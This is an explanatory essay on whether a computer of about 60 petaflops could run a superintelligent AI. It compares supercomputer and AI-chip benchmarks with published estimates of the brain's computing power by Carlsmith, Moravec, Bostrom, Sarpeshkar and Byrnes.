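# Could a 60-Petaflop Supercomputer Run a Superintelligence?

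## The claim and what it depends on

Whether a computer of about 60 petaflops could run a superintelligent AI depends on how much computing power intelligence requires. Sixty petaflops is 60 quadrillion (6e16) arithmetic operations a second, which in the early 2020s was roughly enough to rank among the world's ten fastest supercomputers. People who think such a machine would suffice start from the human brain. They argue that the brain uses a finite amount of computation and evolved under constraints that an engineer can ignore: it has to fit in a skull, run on food, and physically rewire itself to learn. Because software doesn't have these constraints, they expect it to need less computation than the brain for the same work, which would leave a large computer with power to spare. Critics reply either that evolution left little waste to remove, or that neurons do things that chips can imitate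 only with an enormous amount of computation.

The 60-petaflop version of the claim has no standard statement. It combines published arguments about brains, algorithms and hardware, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

### Basic terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is how many a machine does each second. A petaflop/s is 1e15 FLOP/s, and an exaflop/s is a thousand times that. Many of the quantities in this debate are very uncertain, so people compare them in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten.

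Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. A superintelligence greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all of that work, so a program that beats everyone at chess but does nothing else does not qualify.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of stored numbers called weights. Training is the computation that produces a system by adjusting its weights. Running a system, also called inference, means using the finished weights to do work. The 60-petaflop claim is about running a system. Training can take place beforehand on other machines, and the amount of computation it needs is a separate issue. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a system achieves with a given amount of computation, so a new program that matches an old one's results with a tenth of the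 FLOP is ten times as efficient.

Brains consist largely of neurons, which are cells that signal to one another, and supporting cells. A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its connections to other neurons. Each connection is a synapse, and its strength determines how far an arriving spike pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from spiking. Brains learn by physically changing which synapses exist and how strong they are, an ability called plasticity. The weights of an artificial network play a similar role to synaptic strengths, but a computer changes a weight by overwriting a number in memory.

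### What 60 petaflops amounts to

The usual measure of supercomputers is the TOP500, a list first published in 1993 and now released every June and November. Its organisers rank machines by their speed on the High Performance Linpack benchmark (HPL), in which a computer solves a very large set of linear equations where nearly every unknown appears in every equation. HPL requires 64-bit arithmetic, in which each number occupies 64 binary digits and is accurate to about sixteen significant decimal digits. This precision suits simulations of weather or nuclear weapons, where small rounding errors can accumulate.

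A computer of about 60 petaflops ranked tenth on two successive TOP500 lists. TOP500's *November 2022* (2022) puts Tianhe-2A, a machine in Guangzhou from China's National University of Defense Technology, in tenth place with 61.44 petaflop/s. The same machine was tenth again in June 2023, according to TOP500's *Frontier Remains As Sole Exaflop Machine And Retains Top Spot*. In June 2022, the French system Adastra had held tenth place with only 46.1 petaflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022). By November 2023, the American machine Sierra held it with 94.64, according to TOP500's *November 2023* (2023). The lists rank only machines that their owners chose to enter. insideHPC's *TOP500 Frontier Maintains Big Lead* (2022) notes that China had stopped submitting its leading systems, including several that observers believed to be at the exaflop scale. A 60-petaflop computer was therefore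 probably somewhat below tenth in the world.

A 60-petaflop supercomputer is now far from the top of the TOP500 list. In November 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen ranks first with 2.198 exaflop/s, about 37 times as fast, and TOP500 (2026) reports no change in the top ten since June. The Swiss system Alps ranks tenth with 434.9 petaflop/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

All these scores understate what the machines can do for AI. Neural networks work well enough with coarse numbers that developers commonly run them in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, but the circuit that multiplies two of them is much smaller, so more of these circuits fit on a chip. Each number also needs an eighth of the memory and data traffic of a 64-bit number. As a rule of thumb, halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's peak speed, and the gain is often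 larger on AI chips because their makers devote extra area to the short formats.

The size of the gain depends on the machine. TOP500 also reports a mixed-precision benchmark, HPL-MxP, in which a computer does much of the work with shorter numbers and then uses mathematical corrections to recover the 64-bit answer. TOP500 reports that El Capitan, the second-ranked system, is 9.2 times as fast on this test as on the standard one. LineShine, which has no specialised low-precision chips, is only 3.6 times as fast, while SoftBank's CHIE-4 is 24.4 times as fast. A supercomputer with a ranked score of 60 petaflop/s might therefore manage from about 200 petaflop/s to nearly 1.5 exaflop/s on the mixed-precision test. Japan's Fugaku had a ranked score of 442 petaflop/s, but people often introduced it as the first exascale supercomputer because its peak in shorter formats exceeds 1,000 petaflop/s,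 according to TOP500's *November 2021* (2021).

Low precision is the more natural reading for a comparison with the brain, because nobody thinks a synapse works to sixteen decimal places. "Sixty petaflops" below means 6e16 operations a second at whatever precision the AI needs. A top-ten machine of 2022 would usually have exceeded that by a factor of a few, which helps the claim.

Another benchmark, HPCG, gives much lower scores. It imitates scientific programs that spend much of their time fetching data, so its scores depend heavily on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a processor can fetch from memory each second. LineShine leads that ranking too, with 22 petaflop/s, one hundredth of its score on the linear equations. Fugaku's HPCG score is about one twenty-eighth of its linear-equations score. A program that constantly waits for data can thus leave most of a machine's arithmetic capacity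 unused, and a FLOP/s figure alone does not show whether a brain-like program would have this problem.

Sixty petaflops is a small amount of computing for AI chips. The research group Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the speed of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as 1,979 teraFLOP/s (just under 2 petaflop/s) in an 8-bit format, so about thirty H100s would reach 60 petaflops. Google's newer TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations, according to the conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so thirteen would be enough. In 64-bit arithmetic, Nvidia rates the H100 at only about 67 teraFLOP/s, so 60 petaflops would take roughly 900. These chip counts assume peak speeds. Tianhe-2A's 61.44 petaflop/s was about 61% of its theoretical maximum. If an AI program used H100s equally well, it would need about fifty to get 60 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic.

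The world's installed AI computing power is far larger. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reports Epoch AI's July 2026 estimate that just over sixty very large data centres have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide. That implies a world total equivalent to about 44 million H100s, though this is a rough figure because some of the sixty sites were still under construction. A lower Epoch AI figure, more than 15 million, appears in 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report on the November list, and is probably older. At thirty chips each, these totals are enough for between half a million and one and a half million 60-petaflop machines. Even on the 64-bit reading, the 900 chips needed are about one in fifty thousand of the larger total. Computing capacity also rose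 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The list of supercomputers has become a poor guide to where computing power is. The November 2026 edition has 27 new systems, the fewest ever. According to 翁, the organisers say this is because new hardware increasingly goes into large AI clusters. All 500 machines together score 19.57 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, only about 330 times 60 petaflops. If the claim is right, hardware stopped being the obstacle to superintelligence some time ago, and limiting the size of the largest machines would do little to prevent it.

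### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the case for the claim looks like this:

1. The brain reaches human-level intelligence with some amount of computation, B.
2. Sixty petaflops is at least B.
3. Engineered algorithms can reach human level with no more than B, and perhaps with much less.
4. The computation left over can turn human-level ability into superhuman ability.

Brains do not do floating-point arithmetic, so B here means the FLOP/s that a digital computer would need to do the brain's intellectual work in the way the brain does it. The computer can leave out any biological detail that does not affect the result. Under this definition, the first premise is only that B is finite, which few people who work on the question dispute. The second premise depends on the value of B, and estimates of it differ by several orders of magnitude.

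The third premise has a weak half and a strong half. The weak half, that engineers need no more than B, follows almost from the definition: a program that copies the brain's method uses B, so the most efficient program that reaches human level cannot use more. The strong half is that engineers need less than B, and only this half depends on the freedom from rewiring and other biological constraints. How much of the strong half the claim needs depends on the second premise. If B were a thousandth of 60 petaflops, a copy of the brain's method would leave a large surplus. If B were exactly 60 petaflops, a copy would use the whole machine, and any surplus would have to come from better algorithms.

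A little algebra shows the trade. Let k be the number of times by which the best available algorithm is more efficient than the brain's method, and let m be the number of times more computation a superintelligence needs than a human-level system with the same algorithm. A human-level system then needs B/k, a superintelligence needs m × B/k, and the claim is true when

6e16 ≥ m × B / k.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 1e15 FLOP/s and k is 1. The machine could then run sixty human-level systems, and the claim holds if m is 60 or less. If B is 1e17 instead, the machine can't run even one, unless k is also a hundred times larger, in which case it can again run sixty. Two people whose estimates of B differ by a factor of a hundred can therefore reach the same verdict if their estimates of k differ by the same factor in the same direction.

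The formula favors the argument by treating m as a finite number. Extra computation might produce more speed, or more copies of the same mind, without producing better ideas, and then no value of m would be large enough. The fourth premise concerns that possibility, which can't be settled by the size of B.

Three positions on the premises recur in the debate:

- People who hold that a supercomputer is far more than enough accept all four premises, and accept the third in its strong half as well as its weak one.
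- People who hold that the brain is already close to efficient accept the first premise and can accept the second, but deny that algorithms could get far below B, so that the fourth has only as much surplus to draw on as a low value of B provides.
- People who hold that neurons may do what chips do only at great cost accept that the brain reaches human level with some amount of computation, but deny or doubt the second premise, because B could lie far above 6e16 once someone counts it in a chip's operations.

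### A program that exists and a program that people can find

The claim that a 60-petaflop supercomputer could run a superintelligence can mean that some possible program would be superintelligent on that machine, that people could find such a program, or that current methods of building AI lead to one. Each is harder to establish than the one before, and people arguing about the claim often switch between them.

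Whether a superintelligent program exists is a mathematical question, separate from whether anyone knows how to write one. A computer's memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, and either at least one of them would make the machine superintelligent or none would. For example, if a very large number is the product of two secret primes, a one-line program that prints those primes certainly exists and runs in an instant on any computer, but writing it requires knowing the primes. The four premises, read strictly, are about existence. If B is below 6e16, then a program that reaches human level on the machine exists, since one that works as a brain does would qualify, even if neuroscientists never learn enough to write it.

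Finding the program takes a search, which requires effort beyond running the result. Evolution produced the human brain after hundreds of millions of years of trying out nervous systems. AI researchers search by inventing methods and then by training, which is an automated search for good weights. This search can use far more computing power than the machine that will run the program. A 60-petaflop computer performs about 1.9e24 FLOP in a year, which 44 million H100s at their peak 8-bit speed would perform in about 22 seconds. A search across the world's data centres might therefore find a program that no 60-petaflop computer could ever discover, even though thirty of those chips could run it.

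A still narrower question is whether present methods will lead to such a program. Developers now train very large networks on text, images and practice tasks. That approach might produce a superintelligence that needs a thousand times 60 petaflops to run, even if some untried method could produce one that needs far less. It might also stall below human level in some kinds of work. Either outcome would be evidence about today's methods but only weak evidence about what is possible, just as the failure of flapping machines in the nineteenth century was weak evidence about whether an engine and a fixed wing could carry a person. Similarly, a low estimate of B, however secure, would not show when anyone will have the program.

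## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Checking whether 60 petaflops is at least B, the computation that the brain uses, requires an estimate of B. The fullest public attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser there and now head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested some of the arguments that prompted it. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods, which he calls mechanistic, functional, limit and communication.

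### Counting spikes and synapses

Simulating every molecule in a brain would take an enormous amount of computation, so the mechanistic method depends on what a program can leave out. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. Most of the signalling that neuroscientists study consists of spikes arriving at synapses. He therefore multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second and by the FLOP needed to compute the effect of one spike.

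The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which gives 1e14 to 1e15 synapses.

The firing rate is less certain. Neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, and many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed rates close to that. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, mainly because spikes take a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. At 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would need more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire.

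The simplest model of a spike's effect needs one FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage across the receiving neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks eight-bit numbers are probably precise enough for this, since studies suggest that each synapse has only a few or a few dozen distinguishable strengths. His high figure is 100 FLOP per spike. This covers an estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for other complications, such as the randomness with which synapses pass signals on.

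The arithmetic is then:

- Low: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s
- High: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

Sixty petaflops is near the top of this range. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1e15 FLOP/s, one-sixtieth of the machine's speed.

Carlsmith's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation except when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of a millisecond, that means 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second, so 60 petaflops would be too little even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards the wasted updates as an engineering problem, because nothing about an idle synapse requires a calculation. But current chips are much better at doing the same operation on everything than at skipping the parts that don't need it.

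The program also has to calculate when each neuron fires. It may have to check neurons roughly as many times as it processes spikes at synapses, because although synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, each synapse receives a spike at most about once a second, while each neuron may need checking a thousand times a second. The least demanding model that Carlsmith considers is the unit found in most artificial neural networks, which adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. If the program updates it every 10 milliseconds, it needs 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1e13 for the brain. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons, needs 13 FLOP per millisecond per neuron, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of charged atoms through a neuron's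 membrane, needs 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith therefore allows another 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for firing decisions, and he expects that simulating every neuron with Hodgkin–Huxley equations would be more than is needed. Some of his evidence comes from a circuit of about thirty neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Fairly simple neuron models reproduce its rhythms, and simulated circuits with very different synaptic strengths produce nearly the same rhythm, so a copy doesn't have to get every detail right. Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told him that its biology also keeps the transitions between rhythms smooth, which most models fail to do. The most detailed simulations of single neurons suggest that a whole brain would need far more computing power, around 1e21 FLOP/s or higher.

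Learning gets an allowance of up to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, the same as the high figure for transmission. Carlsmith has several reasons for thinking this generous:

- Some of the changes are slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron where many synapses sit, disappear and form over two weeks.
- Simple learning rules are cheap. One family, in which a synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The standard method for training artificial networks roughly doubles the cost of running them.
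- Ordinary signalling takes more than half of the cortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else.

He nevertheless counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method, because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. Konrad Kording, one of the experts he interviewed, suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses. These channels are pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane.

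Brains also signal through hormone-like chemicals that drift between cells, direct electrical contacts between neurons, and the activity of glia, the supporting cells. Carlsmith thinks these add little to the total because most of them are slower, less precise or less common than spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, for example, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. His argument is weaker for the electrical contacts, which work in a fraction of a millisecond. If a program had to update them a thousand times a second, they would have to be about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses to add little to the total.

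The allowances for transmission, firing and learning add up to between 3e13 and 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds these figures to 1e13 and 1e17 because his inputs are too rough to justify the extra precision. The rounding matters slightly for the 60-petaflop claim, because 3e17 FLOP/s is five times the machine's capacity, while 1e17 is less than twice its capacity.

This approach could give an estimate that is too high or too low, and testing it on a well-understood machine shows how large the error can be. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip of the late 2010s, has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles per second. Someone who knew nothing about chips might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching a V100 takes 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 1e14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting neurons could also produce an overestimate. Recordings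 suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions, perhaps because many unreliable cells represent the same quantity. A program that tracked those quantities directly could avoid simulating most of the individual neurons.

Some processes in the brain, however, are much faster than the time steps in these models. Owls have neurons that respond to differences of less than ten microseconds in when a sound reaches each ear. If such precision mattered throughout the brain, the models would need far more computing power. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) judges the reasons to go below his range more compelling than the reasons to go above it. He adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary.

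### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

The functional method avoids most questions about neurons. An estimator picks a part of the brain whose job a computer can do, measures how much computing power that job takes, and scales the figure up to the size of the whole brain.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, made the best-known estimate of this kind in 1988. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which does the first stage of visual processing and passes the results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec took its job to be detecting edges and motion. From his work on robot vision he knew that one such detection takes about 100 calculations, and he assumed ten per second for each fibre because people can't distinguish separate images that arrive faster than that. This gives:

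1e6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 1e9 calculations per second.

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and scaled up from the retina to get 1e14 calculations per second for the brain. If one calculation is about one FLOP, a 60-petaflop machine could run 600 brains.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the multiplier used to scale from the retina to the brain. Carlsmith finds that the brain exceeds the retina by a factor of between 1,000 and a million, depending on whether he compares neurons, energy use, weight or synapses, so Moravec's figure for the retina could imply 1e12 to 1e15 for the brain. The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, and adapts to a huge range of light levels. Artificial networks trained to predict the retina's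 spikes need far more computation than Moravec's edge detectors. Carlsmith scales up two of these networks to estimate 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina, which implies between 1e16 and 1e20 for the brain.

He gives these high figures little weight. The researchers who built the networks were trying to predict spikes accurately and had not looked for the smallest network that could do so, and he was unsure how the computation required would grow from a few cells to a million. The figures still count against the claim more than any other functional evidence, since nearly all of that range lies above 60 petaflops.

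Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient image-recognition program of the time, needs about 1e9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 1e10 FLOP/s. To get from this to a figure for the whole brain, Carlsmith guesses how much more computation the program would need to be as good as a person, and what share of the brain's capacity the task uses. In his middle case, the program needs 100 times as much computation, or 1e12 FLOP/s, and the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, which gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high cases extend the range to between 1e13 and 3e17 FLOP/s.

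He admits that these guesses are largely invented, and he doubts that the share has a definite value. The visual cortex also takes part in predicting, learning and movement, and nobody can say what portion of it a picture classifier replaces. He illustrates the difficulty with a borrowed question, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The same problem affects Eric Drexler's comparisons of AI systems with parts of the brain, which suggest that 1e15 FLOP/s is more than enough. The functional estimates therefore add only modest support to the mechanistic range, although they would have cast doubt on it if they had all been far higher.

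### The ceiling set by heat

The limit method starts from physics and needs no theory of how neurons compute. It rests on Landauer's principle, which gives the least heat that a machine must release when it erases a bit of information. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. The machine has fewer possible states than before, so its entropy has gone down. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the machine has to pass at least as much entropy to its surroundings, and it does that by giving off heat. The minimum per bit is

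E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Brains run at about 310 kelvins, which is 37 °C, so

E = 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules.

A brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. If all of it went into erasing bits at the minimum cost, the brain could erase

20 / 3e-21 ≈ 7e21 bits per second.

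Converting bits to FLOP requires counting the bits erased in a multiplication. A computer takes in two numbers and outputs one, so unless it keeps a copy of an input, it erases at least as many bits as one number contains. With 8-bit numbers, an ideal computer running on the brain's power supply could therefore perform about 1e21 FLOP/s. Current multiplier designs also erase bits in intermediate steps, about 500 for an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the figure to 1e19.

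This is not a strict upper bound on the computing power needed to match a brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but a computer can in theory do any calculation while erasing almost nothing, by keeping enough intermediate results to run every step backwards. If brains worked like that, they could do the equivalent of far more than 7e21 FLOP/s on 20 watts.

Most of the physicists and computer scientists who discussed the point with Carlsmith thought this very unlikely, because brains are warm, noisy and wasteful by the standards of such computing. A single spike in the cortex gives off more than ten billion times the minimum heat for one bit. The brain's chemical fuel, ATP, comes in packets that each release about 25 kT of energy. A brain can use at most about 2e20 packets a second, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano was very confident that it needs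 at least ten of them to do the work of one FLOP. That would put the limit at 2e19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument, based on the brain's observed energy use, more convincing than Landauer's principle itself.

Even so, the ceiling is too high to support the 60-petaflop claim. At 7e21 it is more than 100,000 times what the machine can do, and at 2e19 it is over 300 times. The heat limit can rule out the most extreme estimates of B, but it can't show that B is below 6e16.

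The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast the brain moves information. For example, it can use traversed edges per second, a measure of how quickly a supercomputer moves data through a network. Carlsmith puts little weight on this method because he had not checked the figures.

### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that a computer could match the human brain's abilities with 1e15 FLOP/s, and he puts the chance that more than 1e21 is necessary at under 10%. Sixty petaflops is 6e16 FLOP/s, 60 times the lower figure, so on his view it is at least as likely to be enough, and presumably more likely. But his estimates leave a real possibility that the machine falls short, perhaps by several orders of magnitude.

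These estimates are personal judgements. Carlsmith notes that he is not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter, and that his way of finding experts may have favoured people who lean towards low figures. A shortage of data is only part of the difficulty. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet at the time of his report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. With so little evidence, the answer depends largely on whether experts start from simple models and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, as some do, or start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that anything can be left out.

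He also warns that the right software may be very hard to create, and that training it can take far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, used about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture but about 1e19 to train, a billion times as much.

The computer also needs enough memory, and fast enough connections, to keep its arithmetic units busy. Carlsmith assumes that it has both, but his own figures suggest that memory could be a serious constraint. Ten V100s provide 1e15 FLOP/s. At one byte per synapse, the synapses of one brain fill 1e14 to 1e15 bytes. A V100 holds about 3e10 bytes, so storing them takes 3,000 to 30,000 chips. A 60-petaflop machine made of 600 V100s would have between a fifth and a fiftieth of the memory required. Slower memory outside the chips could hold the rest, but the chips would then have to wait for data. A program that needs fewer stored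 numbers than the brain has synapses would reduce the problem.

### Other estimates

Carlsmith's central figure is lower than several older ones, mostly because he assumes that neurons fire less often. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 1e11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and gave the result as about 1e17 operations per second. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 1e14 connections by 200 calculations per second and got 2e16. With one signal per second, Bostrom's figure falls to about 1e15 and Kurzweil's to 1e14. The rough agreement among such estimates is weak evidence that they are right, since they all assume that events at synapses are the right thing to count.

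Kurzweil later estimated 1e14 to 1e15 calculations per second from computer models of hearing and of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. He estimated 1e19 for a simulation accurate enough to reproduce a particular person's personality, assuming a thousand calculations for every spike through a synapse.

In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated the brain's computing power at 6e16 FLOP/s, or 60 petaflops, as a lower bound. He multiplied 2.4e14 synapses by five spikes per second and 50 FLOP per spike, of which 40 are for the timing of the synapse's effect and 10 for learning. If he is right, a 60-petaflop machine has at best just enough computing power for one brain. At one spike per second, the same method gives 1.2e16 FLOP/s, and the machine could run five brains.

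AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected published estimates in *Brain performance in FLOPS* and found that they range from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s. The group warns that some of them do not look credible and that it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. Many of the highest are for something different, the computing power needed to emulate a human brain, which means copying its workings in software. In 2008, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg estimated that this would take 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 1e22 for a model that includes the electrical behaviour within each neuron, and 1e25 for one that tracks the cell's chemistry.

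The figure of 1e25 is more than a thousand times the 7e21 bits that a 20-watt brain could erase in a second. It measures how much arithmetic a digital computer needs to imitate the brain's chemistry. Simulating a falling raindrop can likewise take far more arithmetic than anyone would say the raindrop performs. The figure would be a good estimate of B only if the brain's abilities depended on chemical detail that no program could summarise.

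### Why enough is not the least

Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to counting the bricks in a bridge. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river studies the only bridge already there and finds that it contains 100,000 bricks. She learns that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a better design would need 50,000 or 500.

The same holds for brains and algorithms. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes an enormous number of spikes, while a chip does it in a single FLOP. This is an extreme case because brains did not evolve to do arithmetic, and the gap may be much smaller for recognising a face or planning a journey. Christiano expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. The minimum computing power needed for those tasks would not be far below B. Carlsmith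 did not investigate how low the minimum might be, so his report supports the weak half of the third premise, that engineers need no more than B, and leaves the strong half open.

An estimate could count the same efficiency gain twice. If a program replaces thousands of noisy neurons with the ten quantities they represent, one person may call it a leaner copy of the brain's method and report a lower B, while another may call it a new algorithm and report a higher k, the factor by which software improves on the brain. Either is reasonable, because only B/k enters the formula. But anyone who cites the redundancy of neurons to lower B to 1e13 can't cite it again to raise k.

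### Sixty petaflops measured in brains

Dividing the machine's 6e16 FLOP/s by an estimate of the FLOP/s needed to match one brain gives the number of human-level systems the machine could run at the brain's speed, if the software existed and it had enough memory.

| FLOP/s for one brain | Where the figure comes from | Brains in 60 petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 6,000 |
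| 1e14 | Moravec's retina estimate | 600 |
| 1e15 | Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 60 |
| 1e17 | Top of the mechanistic range; Bostrom in 1998 | 0.6 |
| 1e18 | Sandberg and Bostrom's network of spiking neurons | 0.06 |
| 1e21 | Carlsmith: under 10% chance that more is needed | 0.00006 |

If the machine has room to store the mind, a fraction of a brain in the last column means that the mind would run more slowly than a human's, not that it would be less intelligent. At 1e17 FLOP/s per brain, the computer would need 1.7 seconds to do one second of human thinking, which would hardly matter for writing a proof. At 1e18, it would need 17 seconds, so an eight-hour working day would take more than five days. At 1e21, it would need over four and a half hours, and the same working day would take about 15 years.

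## The view that a supercomputer is far more than enough

Some people think that a home computer could run a human-level mind. If they are right, a 60-petaflop machine could run hundreds of such minds at once, or by one estimate tens of billions. They argue for this in two ways. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues mostly that the brain does less computation than people assume (a low B). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who warns that superintelligence would kill everyone, argues mostly that better algorithms could do the brain's work with much less computation (a high k).

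### Byrnes's gaming card

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), asks how much computing power an AI would need to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that researchers already know how to build such an AI and have spent about three years making it efficient. If so, he is 75% confident that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, the top consumer graphics card of the time, would run it at human speed. He is 85% confident that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 would run it at at least a fifth of human speed. An RTX 4090 performs about 8.3e13 FLOP/s, so a 60-petaflop supercomputer is about 720 times as fast.

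His estimate starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes and synapses and moves towards the low end at each step:

1. He takes 1e14 synapses, not 1e15. He traces the higher number to an unexplained figure in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and to several roundings in the same direction. Some neurons in the cortex have thousands of synapses each, but many neurons elsewhere have fewer.
2. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and account for few synapses. To be careful he still allows 1e13 to 1e14 spikes through synapses per second.
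3. He allows 1 FLOP per spike, where Carlsmith allows up to 100.

The top of the resulting range is 1e14 FLOP/s, and at that rate the supercomputer could run 600 minds. Byrnes calls the figure a very conservative upper bound because it leaves out several possible reductions in computation. The largest comes from programming the brain's learning methods directly instead of simulating the cells that carry them out, which might take perhaps 100 times less computation. He admits he has no justification for the size of that factor. If it is right, one mind needs 1e12 FLOP/s or less, and the machine could run 60,000.

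Counting one FLOP per spike is the least secure step. Byrnes bases it partly on a model of dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. In a simplified version, synapses sit in clusters of ten, and a cluster triggers a local spike only if all ten receive a signal at once. A program could check this with AND and OR operations, which take far less circuitry than a multiplication. But Byrnes strongly suspects that dendrites do other things too. A commenter who works on chips for running AI objected that synapses differ in strength, so each arriving spike requires a multiplication and an addition. Byrnes replied that neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether some synapses have graded strengths or are either on or off.

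That commenter's own estimate for the brain was 6.8e16 operations per second, slightly more than 60 petaflops. It assumes 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times a second, so nearly all of the operations are spent on inactive synapses. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, argued for the equivalent of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 1e17 FLOP/s for 1e14 synapses. By either estimate, the supercomputer can't quite run one brain at full speed. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3e17 FLOP/s for running a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, even though the AI in their question could be less capable than von Neumann. Byrnes thinks their median was more than 3,000 times too high, and speculates that they were imagining a much larger version of existing language models.

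Byrnes's conclusion depends little on better algorithms. He writes that when people propose a design for intelligence, he usually thinks that the brain already works that way or that its way is better. He expects to save about a factor of two by leaving out functions such as smell, "not orders of magnitude". He mentions a larger but uncertain gain from tuning the brain's architecture for science, but he doesn't rely on it. His claim therefore depends mainly on a low B. If Dalrymple's 1e17 were right, a k of two would reduce the requirement to 5e16, and the supercomputer could run only one human-level mind.

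Byrnes also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Because the supercomputer has the computing power of only 720 gaming cards, an error that large would mean it couldn't run even one mind at human speed. He thinks the most likely way is that researchers miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and compensate with bigger machines. Another is that people build AGI from a needlessly complicated algorithm in which only one small part contributes to the result. In both cases, the efficient program could still exist, but researchers would not have found it.

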